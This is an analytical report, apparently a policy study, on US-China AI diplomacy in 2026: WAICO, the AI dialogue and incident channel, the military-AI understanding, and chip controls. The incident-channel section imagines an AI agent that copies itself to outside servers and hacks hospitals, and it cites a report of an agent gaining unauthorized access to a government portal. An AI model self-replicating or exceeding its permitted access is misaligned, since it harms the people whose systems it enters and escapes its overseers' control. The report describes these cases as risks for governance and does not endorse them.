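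Xi made these offers to developing countries and regional groupings, whether or not their governments joined WAICO. India belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, Egypt to the African Union and the Arab League, and Mexico to the Latin American community, so all three could in principle use a Chinese-backed center without joining. Offering aid to non-members weakens the suspicion that Beijing used it to recruit founding members, but it also gives hesitant governments less reason to join.

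The planning agency's cooperation plan, issued the same day, is equally open. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists AI applications and talent among the plan's eight areas. The plan also calls for cooperation under "AI Plus", China's policy of bringing AI into every industry. Xinhua lists nearly the same tasks for WAICO, which supports Trivium China's description of the plan as the organization's to-do list. Alongside the plan, the agency published ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years. This cooperation therefore predates WAICO, and China can continue it without the organization.

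In September, China held the first large training event after the founding, a week-long workshop at Peking University attended by representatives of 37 countries. Mao Ning, commenting on the opening, said that China had established WAICO to make AI more accessible and help countries of the Global South find a path suited to their needs. In Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026), Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warns against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolize AI, and against the "law of the jungle".

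Liu also offered a standard for judging the program when he said that capacity building should help developing countries acquire the underlying abilities to develop AI on their own, rather than be one-way provision. WAICO's role in matching AI suppliers with buyers could work against this goal, because China is by far the largest supplier among the known members and most matches would probably be between Chinese companies and foreign buyers. A ministry would gain some independence by learning to adapt an open Chinese model on its own servers, but renting a finished service from a single Chinese company would mainly change its supplier.

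### Inside or outside the United Nations

Beijing calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but it created WAICO by a separate treaty. China Economic Review, summarizing a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes the founding as a push to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". Critics can also point out that China proposed the organization, hosts it, was the first to ratify the treaty and speaks for the organization in public.

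Supporters point out that the agreement invokes the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the conference. There, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed "a seat at the table". Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. *World AI Conference* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, featured foreign guests who welcomed WAICO, but CGTN was unlikely to include critics in its coverage of Xi's announcement.

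The appeal to the Charter is weak evidence of a link with the UN, because many treaties contain such language, including NATO's founding treaty. Guterres's presence is better evidence that he did not regard WAICO as a threat, but it did not bring the organization into the UN system. His phrase "natural development" is also generous, because the 2023 Initiative supported discussing a new AI institution at the United Nations, where all 193 members could have taken part, while 29 governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

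WAICO is independent of the UN but could later join the UN system, as the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization did. Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and belongs to the system through a formal agreement that the General Assembly approved. Seeking such an agreement would be the clearest way for Beijing to prove that it means what it says about the UN being the main channel. So far, Xinhua has reported only that members will "explore cooperation" with the UN and other organizations.

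*Economic Daily* says, with good reason, that poorer countries' representation in AI governance is seriously inadequate. Of the 29 countries that signed in Shanghai, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the best-known international text on the dangers of advanced AI. Countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Uzbekistan had no part in writing it, but WAICO offers them a place from the start.

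It is less clear how much influence a place in WAICO gives a country. WAICO has no evident authority over the mostly American companies that make the strongest models. Countries that want a say in global rules already have the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The argument that countries are excluded from rule-making therefore supports the UN forum at least as well as WAICO. *Economic Daily* also complains that AI governance is fragmented, but another organization with a partly overlapping purpose could fragment it further.

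For now, the UN bodies produce scientific assessments and hold debates, while WAICO's priorities are mostly practical, so a government could sensibly use the UN for debate and WAICO for training. The two would conflict if WAICO began to adopt its own standards or if its members agreed on positions there before voting at the UN, where a bloc of 38 would be about a fifth of the General Assembly. China has announced no such plan, but the possibility is worth watching given Thibaut's account of Beijing's patient coalition-building at the UN.

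### Whether WAICO could host a US-China guardrail

WAICO is poorly suited to any guardrail that restrains both China and the United States, mainly because the United States is not a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency could serve Washington and Moscow during the Cold War because both belonged to it. Beijing has not disclosed whether the WAICO agreement allows observers, so an American government that wanted to take part as one might not be able to.

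Several kinds of guardrail would be hard to run through WAICO even if the United States joined. A warning about an AI incident has to reach the other government quickly and in confidence, and neither government would want to share the details with dozens of others. When Xi and Trump agreed on an incident channel in September, they kept it between their two governments. A rule on nuclear weapons would fall outside WAICO's remit if the organization covers only civilian AI. Comparing tests of advanced models would require expert staff whom both governments trusted with company secrets, and WAICO has not announced any staff.

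Chinese officials have not proposed WAICO for this purpose either. Using it to settle issues between the two leading AI powers would make it less appealing to developing countries.

WAICO could be more useful after a bilateral agreement than before one. If the United States and China agreed on a common way to report AI incidents or to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, most other governments would still need training to use it. China could offer that training through WAICO, and the United States could do the same with its allies without joining the organization.

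## September to December 2026: the AI dialogue, the incident channel and human control

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump on September 20, 2026, during trade talks in New York. Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Their governments then announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese readout of that meeting mentions human control of AI but nothing military.

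### A dialogue inside the trade talks

In May, Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments planned to meet before Xi's state visit. Bessent and Greer eventually met Vice Premier He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters.

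Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc, he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as arguing that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Stanciuc also cites a Nikkei report that the Americans intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They also wanted AI companies in both countries to share information about threats.

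China's first account of the meeting was one sentence at the end of a Xinhua report, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). It says that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", and the report does not mention the American proposal. On September 24 the Chinese commerce ministry gave the meeting a higher status when its spokesperson, He Yadong, called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He had to specify the mechanism because the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

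The head of a foreign ministry department had met officials from the National Security Council and the State Department in Geneva. In New York, a vice premier and a cabinet secretary led the two sides, and both brought their trade negotiators. Their higher rank probably helped the idea of an incident channel reach the two presidents within days. But neither He Lifeng nor Bessent runs an agency that tests AI models or defends computer networks, and trade negotiators may be tempted to treat safety as another thing to bargain over.

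The arrangement may also depend heavily on the people involved. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

### Trump and Xi at the White House

On the morning of September 24, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also quotes the end of the post: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Trump presumably meant that the Department of Justice could prosecute harmful uses of AI and that no new rules were needed.

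A few hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI and to keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. Chinese officials had objected when an American president asked for guardrails in 2021, but by September 2026 Xi was publicly asking for more safeguards than Trump was.

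The two governments were closer in substance than their leaders' remarks suggest. Xi did not propose a rule, a test or a limit on any particular system, and the most concrete idea under discussion, the notification mechanism, came from Trump's Treasury secretary. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture does not fully match its private diplomacy.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On that view, a private line between two governments is acceptable but common rules for every country are not.

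Each government also suspected that caution about AI would help the other. Trump has said that slowing AI development would let China catch up. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese state-backed media had attacked similar warnings from Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, as scaremongering meant to help the United States. The article says the rhetoric cooled before the summit, particularly on the Chinese side.

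Roytburg suggests that Xi borrowed his phrase from the UN Security Council, where speakers had called for human control of AI the day before. But Xi's 2023 Initiative had already asked developers to keep AI under human control, and Li Qiang had repeated the principle in July 2025.

Xi was more specific about the rivalry in Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He described China and the United States as two major AI countries that "compete, but can cooperate even more", and said each should play to its strengths "rather than guard against each other". Elsewhere in the readout, he said the two countries could help each other succeed through healthy competition.

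In those remarks, Xi stated as fact that the two countries compete in AI. Mao Ning had left that question open in June, when she said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI. Xi still put cooperation first, as he had in the four layers of constructive strategic stability.

The Chinese verb for "guard against each other", *shefang*, also means to fortify a position, and Chinese readers probably thought of export controls. In the next sentence Xi asked the two countries to guard together against the misuse and malicious use of AI. He was directing these precautions at third parties such as criminals, which fits the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent had described in May. American guardrails were also meant to keep the two governments from harming each other through a false alarm or a miscalculation, a danger that Xi's sentences on AI do not address.

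The readout also attributes to Trump the remark that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Trump may well have said so in private, but the remark is very different from his post that morning. Chinese officials had recorded Biden's assurances in the same way in April 2024.

### The two September texts

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied on Saturday with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews printed the AI passages from both texts together.

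| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Agreement on that name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
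| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The American and Chinese passages match almost word for word except for the name of the technology, so officials from both countries probably negotiated them together. In April 2024, by contrast, the White House mentioned only AI risks, while Beijing also mentioned cooperation. The September wording, "risks and benefits", covers both the American and the Chinese concerns.

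*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But the Chinese foreign ministry used "AI" throughout its list the next day, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Xinhua had even used the ordinary Chinese term for AI when translating Trump's remarks of September 24. Xi may have accepted the phrase politely in conversation, or agreed only that Americans could use it.

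This could matter for the channel because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, and an "SI incident" in that sense would exclude accidents with more ordinary systems. The White House uses "superintelligence" as a synonym for AI, so it probably intends no such limit, but officials who have to decide within minutes whether to send a warning would need one agreed term. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had recommended a dialogue on terminology, according to AI Safety in China.

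The difference in dates is smaller. "In November" means the meeting is to take place that month, while "by November" would also allow an earlier one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York talks were the first.

Neither passage mentions human control, although Xi had asked for it in front of reporters on September 24. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails may be the reason. The passages also omit AI misuse, which Xi had raised in the talks, and do not name the officials who will lead the dialogue or the offices that will run the channel.

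AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries' plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" appears in a separate paragraph at the end. The AI channel therefore seems to be separate from the military one, so if an AI system on a warship malfunctioned, officials would first have to work out which channel to use.

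CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Beijing instead emphasized that the dialogue was a way to develop AI as well as contain its dangers, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

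### How an incident channel would have to work

Suppose engineers at a Chinese company discover that one of their AI agents has copied itself to outside servers and is breaking into hospital networks in the United States. American officials can see the attack but not its cause, and may conclude that the Chinese state ordered it. An incident channel is meant to get the true explanation to Washington before anyone retaliates.

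The two governments first need to agree on what triggers a warning. Bessent's proposal in New York set the threshold at a national security event. With a threshold that high, officials would avoid a stream of minor reports but get warnings later, since engineers may not know how serious an accident is until the damage has spread. If the threshold were lower, such as any loss of control over an agent that can reach the internet, officials would get earlier notice but more false alarms.

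The governments may also disagree about which harms count as incidents. Bessent said that he and He Lifeng had discussed uncontrolled agents and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological threats, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). The article adds that China's spy chief had warned in September about AI as a tool of "cognitive" warfare against the government. Chinese security officials might see a flood of AI-generated criticism of the Communist Party as a national security event, while an American official would probably call most of it free speech and refuse to treat it as an incident.

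In the hospital example, the company knows first, so it must tell Beijing before Beijing can warn Washington. According to Brown, Bessent said that the US government's reviews of new models are voluntary, though the government reserves the right to intervene. Federal officials may therefore know little about a model before something goes wrong with it. Each government also needs an office that answers at any hour and can reach both technical experts and political leaders. The trade teams that negotiated the channel are not an obvious choice for this role.

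Deciding who should send a warning is harder when the model is open. A Chinese company may publish a model that a criminal in a third country downloads, modifies and uses against an American bank. Beijing might learn of the attack from the news. Bessent raised this problem when he described Chinese open models as 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, without guardrails and available anywhere. A rule requiring each government to report what its companies' systems do would miss such cases unless it also covered models that have left the companies' control.

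The warning's content is a compromise between usefulness and secrecy. To defend the hospitals, American officials would want to know which model was involved, how it was getting in, whether it was still running and how to recognize its traffic. Chinese officials would not want to reveal the model's inner workings or its developer's security weaknesses, and they would also worry about admitting fault. The two governments could make disclosure easier by agreeing in advance on a short standard form and promising not to treat a warning as an admission of fault.

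A warning is useful only if the other side believes it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame it on a runaway AI agent, so the recipient would need a way to check the claim. The recipient might ask for evidence that the company had shut the system down, or compare the warning with what its own experts observed. Without an agreed procedure for follow-up questions, a warning could increase suspicion.

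In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would cover most of these problems. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterward. They base it partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from that precedent that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in attending. The body's subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, while existing defense channels would handle military AI.

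Routine contact is probably the most valuable part of this plan, because officials who have exchanged minor reports for a year will find an urgent one easier to judge. China-US Focus doubts that an AI hotline would be worth much, since the two countries have had trouble with earlier crisis lines.

Warnings could go in either direction. As an example of a real incident, Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that the episode helped persuade Beijing of how powerful the technology was. A channel that covered this case would have required Washington to warn Beijing and acknowledge that an American company was holding the data. Other incidents might fall outside the channel. ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not help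 Australia.

The governments have published very little of this design. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each government would tell the other. The American proposal uses a national security event as the threshold, but neither September text adopts that threshold. A week after the governments announced the channel, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The two presidents had apparently approved the idea of a channel and left the procedure for later. ChinaTechNews's comparison with a nuclear hotline is therefore premature.

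On September 23, Amodei had recommended to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and only then build a global alert system. Washington and Beijing began with the alert system, which was easier because a warning line does not forbid anything or require either government to admit inspectors.

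### Bessent's agenda for November

Bessent set out his aims for the next stage in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit group in New York. The Straits Times reports that the Shenzhen meeting was to advance the dialogue, which he said was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to trade testing methods and compare how they keep human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". He said again that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents.

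This went well beyond Trump's wish to leave AI where it was. Bessent also said the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", which is close to the Biden administration's idea of managed competition. The reference to human judgment brought the American agenda nearer to the position Xi had taken publicly in September. Bessent asked for more on testing methods than Xi had mentioned.

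### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the APEC summit. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026).

| | Bessent, November 20 | Chinese readout, November 19 |
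|---|---|---|
| Human role | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" | AI always remains under human control |
| Military action | No major operation without a human | Not mentioned |
| Dangers | "Dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks | AI safety risks, with no examples |
| Name of the technology | "SI" | "AI" in Xi's remarks, "super intelligence" in Trump's |

Bessent's account contains two different rules. The first would require people to take part in every military decision an AI system makes, including those of an automatic defense that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The second forbids AI to act alone only in "major military actions", so it might allow the same missile defense. The report of the interview does not explain which rule the presidents accepted or what makes an action major. It mentions other safeguards without listing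 them.

Even the narrower rule covers more than the Lima statement of 2024, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it gives humans a weaker role than the control the presidents endorsed at Lima, since a person can be "involved" in an operation merely by approving a list of targets that a machine has drawn up. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

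Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so the risks he mentioned could include military ones, and AI under human control would not start a war by itself. Xi's statement is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. It is unclear whether Beijing has confirmed the military point separately.

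The omission from the readout is only weak evidence that Xi refused. After Lima, Beijing confirmed the point about prudent military AI only in its second, longer account. Beijing also had little reason to object to a promise with no inspections, definitions or deadline.

There are also reasons to be cautious about Bessent's version. He was listing the achievements of a presidential trip. Two months earlier, the White House had announced an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials did not follow it. At Lima, Beijing put the nuclear commitment in its main readout, which suggests that it will publish a promise about military AI when it wants others to rely on the promise. Most likely, Trump and Xi agreed on the general principle in conversation and Bessent stated it more precisely than they had. Such an understanding may discourage the most reckless uses of AI, but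 neither government could easily accuse the other of breaking it.

Xinhua changed its treatment of "super intelligence" in Shenzhen, where it used the literal Chinese equivalent, *chaoji zhineng*, in reporting that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm goods, energy and super intelligence. Xi's own sentence still used the ordinary word for AI. Chinese officials seem willing to attribute the term to Trump without adopting it.

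The Shenzhen readout does not contain the word "competition", which Xi had used about AI in September. But Xi said the two countries should "constructively manage" differences they cannot resolve for now and keep disputes from escalating, which is most of what Americans mean by managed competition. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies must keep their lead. He thus treated human control as a limit that would hold however hard the two countries competed, much as the Biden administration had described guardrails.

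### The November session and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and He Lifeng attended it, so officials could count the presidents' discussion, or a conversation around it, as the promised session. But Xinhua's readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, and the Reuters report on Bessent's interview does not describe a session. Neither account mentions the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected ten days earlier.

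Xi may have noticed that officials' work was lagging behind the presidents' announcements. He said in Shenzhen that the key was to act on what the two presidents had already agreed and that communication between their teams "must keep up". He was talking about the whole relationship, but the remark also applies to the AI talks. The presidents had discussed AI at three meetings in six months, while their officials had held one confirmed dialogue, as part of a trade negotiation. But the talks continued despite friction over technology, since the presidents met three days after Washington tightened its chip rules.

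The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for constructive strategic stability. The readout gives no deadline for the plan and does not list the subjects it will cover. If the plan includes AI, it could add details missing from the September texts, such as a schedule for the dialogue and the names of the offices responsible for the channel.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

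The G20 summit in Miami is unlikely to produce common rules on AI because, as Stan reports, Washington has asked the group not to govern the technology. Any progress there on the incident channel would have to come from the two presidents' meeting.

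## What Beijing asks in return and what it has not offered

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. Two Chinese ministries protested the next day and promised to respond, but the presidents still met and discussed AI. Since the Geneva talks of 2024, Chinese officials have generally pressed their demands alongside the AI diplomacy without publicly making one depend on the other.

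### Four demands

The demand closest to AI is an end to "technological blockades", a phrase that covers American export controls without naming them. On July 16, 2026, the day 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, Lin Jian told reporters that China opposed such blockades and the drawing of ideological lines. According to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026), he also offered to share Chinese experience with AI and called for narrowing the digital divide. He complained about the blockades but set no terms for talks with Washington. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had raised the same controls in May 2024 and won no concessions, yet three months later Beijing agreed in principle to a second round.

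Wang Yi raised the demand for equal treatment with Sullivan in August 2024, insisting that neither country act from a position of strength. He agreed to more AI talks at the same meeting, without waiting for Washington to comply. By 2026 the demand extended to commerce. China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that on October 20 the Chinese commerce ministry objected to an American order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. A spokesperson called the companies' services safe and reliable.

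That grievance is weaker than the one about chips, because choosing software for government offices does not stop a Chinese company from building a model or selling it elsewhere. But Beijing can fairly point to a tension in the American position. Bessent wants the two governments to compare how they test advanced models, while the order excludes products because of where their makers come from, regardless of test results.

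The demand Beijing has enforced concerns Taiwan, though it has not enforced it in the AI talks. On July 17, 2024, when Lin Jian announced the suspension of nuclear arms control talks over arms sales to Taiwan, he made further communication conditional on the United States respecting China's core interests. On May 15, 2026, Wang Yi included Taiwan in his "bottom line" for the whole relationship, but Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue four days later, even though the American fact sheet had not mentioned Taiwan. A large arms sale could still interrupt the dialogue, and the 2024 suspension is the best precedent for that.

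Xi demanded respect for China's right to develop in his call with Biden on April 2, 2024. Both governments' accounts of the call also mentioned the coming AI talks. Wang Yi included the right to develop in his bottom line two years later, and the commerce ministry cited China's "development interests" in its protest of November 17, 2026. Beijing has not named the right as a condition for discussing AI.

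When Beijing states a condition, as it did for the nuclear talks, American negotiators know roughly what to give and what should follow. Its complaints about chips include no such terms, so if Washington lifted a chip rule, Beijing would have no stated obligation to do anything about AI safety. Chinese officials may set clearer terms in private. The second Geneva round never took place, but neither government has said that chips or Taiwan were the reason.

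### What chip access is worth

Washington has loosened its chip controls twice since the middle of 2025, first for Nvidia's H20 and then for the more powerful H200. Chinese customs blocked the H200. Washington had cleared companies including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com to buy it, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. By July 2026 "very few" had been delivered to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to an American trade official.

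On November 20, Bessent described the shortage differently, as a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, AsiaOne reports. He said the buyers were trying to build their own "chip stack", meaning chips and the software and tools that make them useful. He thought they were probably many years behind.

A company has little reason to order chips that customs will not release, so the low number of orders is a poor measure of what Chinese companies want. Their use of foreign data centers is a better measure. They had been renting American chips in Southeast Asia and Brazil and training models on them remotely, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). Chinese developers evidently still wanted American computing power, but their government limited how much of it came into the country.

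The two policies are reasonably consistent. If the largest Chinese companies filled their data centers with H200s, domestic chipmakers would lose the customers whose money and technical feedback they need to improve. Protecting those chipmakers leaves Chinese AI developers with weaker hardware at home. Renting abroad eased this problem, because a company could train its most demanding models on American chips in Malaysia while buying Chinese ones for its own data centers. Beijing has not described its policy in these terms, but this reasoning would explain why it turned away American chips at the border and then protested when Washington restricted them elsewhere.

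The November rule was aimed at Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) says the rule concerns "remote access to American super intelligence technology" and lists the five countries it covers: Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to companies there, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China must also obtain an American license within 90 days or face further restrictions. The Commerce Department will decide each application separately, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

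Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil had all signed the WAICO agreement in July. The rule does not look like a penalty for joining, because it treats Singapore the same way, and Singapore had not signed by the end of that month. But a Malaysian data center may now have to choose between its Chinese customers and its American chips, despite Xinhua's assurance that WAICO members could go on cooperating with third parties.

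Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings. The commerce ministry also accused Washington of departing from the presidents' consensus. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said which understanding Washington had broken. Nye had predicted that Beijing would use constructive strategic stability in this way.

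Beijing's threat of countermeasures left room to bargain. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the threat came days before the summit and depended on Washington enforcing the rule. The commerce ministry also asked the United States to return to consultation to resolve differences, and did not specify the countermeasures. If the 90 days run from the announcement, the deadline falls in mid-February 2027, about two months after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami.

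Whether chip access can still win concessions from Beijing depends on which chips Washington offers and for how long. The H200 appears to give Washington very little leverage, since Beijing would not even accept delivery. Washington got nothing on AI after relaxing its rule on the chip, but this is an incomplete test, because Washington did not publicly ask for anything on AI and neither government has described the decision as part of a bargain over AI safety.

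Other kinds of access are probably worth more to Beijing. It threatened countermeasures over remote computing, which suggests that it would value regaining that access. A government that wants its own chip industry should also care more about chipmaking machines than about finished chips. But the American plan of July 2025 called for tighter controls on parts for those machines, so Beijing's greatest need is also what Washington is least willing to sell. Trump has also held what Bessent called a "very firm line" against anything more advanced than the H200.

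Access to American chips is worth even less to Beijing in a trade because Washington could cut it off. The Commerce Department can refuse or withdraw a license, and the November rule showed Chinese companies that the department could also restrict computing power they were already renting. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a lasting limit on AI in exchange for chips would risk losing the chips and still being bound by the limit. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, Washington will keep some leverage for years. But it can use that leverage only if Beijing believes the access will last, and each new restriction makes that harder to believe.

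### The call for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about these appeals on each of the next two working days, and Guo Jiakun gave two rather different answers.

On Monday he was dismissive. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports him as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest. Xinhua's Chinese report is a little milder. In it, he objects to spreading various "threat narratives", which could refer to American warnings about China as well as about AI. Stan took the remark as a rejection of the slowdown proposal.

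A reporter asked Guo on Tuesday to explain the ministry's view and how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. This time he took the danger more seriously. He said that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had published the day before. The framework updates an official classification of AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory measures against them.

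Guo did not say whether China would slow its AI development. Xinhua's Chinese transcript includes the question about biological weapons, but he spoke only of risks and misuse in general. He treated rapid progress as a reason for better safeguards and never proposed slowing it. This suggests that he did not favor a slowdown, though he did not rule one out. He also said that no country or company could find an effective solution alone, which could be an argument for slowing down together or a polite way to avoid the question.

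Guo had no offer from Washington to accept or refuse. The appeal came from company executives, and Trump had said that slowing down would let China catch up. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese promise to slow down would therefore have been unilateral, and made by the country that was behind. Beijing's answer would reveal more if an American president proposed that both countries slow down together.

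### Computing power, inspections and open models

Specialists who want firmer limits on AI often propose a cap on computing power. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of chips, so a government could set a maximum for a single model or a whole data center. China's action plans of 2025 and 2026 both promote computing power, which suggests that Beijing is not inclined toward a cap, but neither plan explicitly rejects one.

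Beijing's interest in a cap would depend on where the two governments set it. A cap just above what the largest American developers use today would restrain them first and give Chinese companies time to catch up, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably support it. A cap that limited each country to the chips it already had would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would probably regard it as another export control.

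Any cap would also need inspections or other verification, since neither government would trust the other's word. Inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips a data center held and what its operators had used them for. That information could reveal trade secrets and, at some data centers, military work. None of the understandings on AI that the two governments have published since 2024 includes a way to check compliance, and Washington is as responsible for that gap as Beijing.

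Beijing's nuclear policy suggests why it is reluctant. It has been unwilling to reveal the size and location of its much smaller nuclear force, and a count of its chips would expose a similar weakness. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes an early 2026 article by Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, who wrote that secrecy makes rules on military AI extremely difficult to verify and enforce. He described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would benefit from shared rules but fears that the other will break them. Jin was explaining why both countries avoid such rules, and a signed newspaper article does not commit the government.

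Beijing would give up more by accepting limits on open-weight models than by agreeing to a hotline. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safety features. A developer cannot recall published weights. A limit might require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to keep the strongest models private. Bessent complained in September about powerful Chinese open models that lack guardrails, but he did not publicly propose a ban on releasing them.

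Chinese policy favors openness in both the Action Plan and WAICO's program, and free models have won Chinese companies users in countries that Beijing is courting. But the Action Plan also calls for safety guidelines for open-source work, so Beijing could accept testing before release without abandoning open models. It would be harder for Beijing to agree to withhold China's best models, and Washington is in a weak position to ask for that because its own 2025 plan also supports open models.

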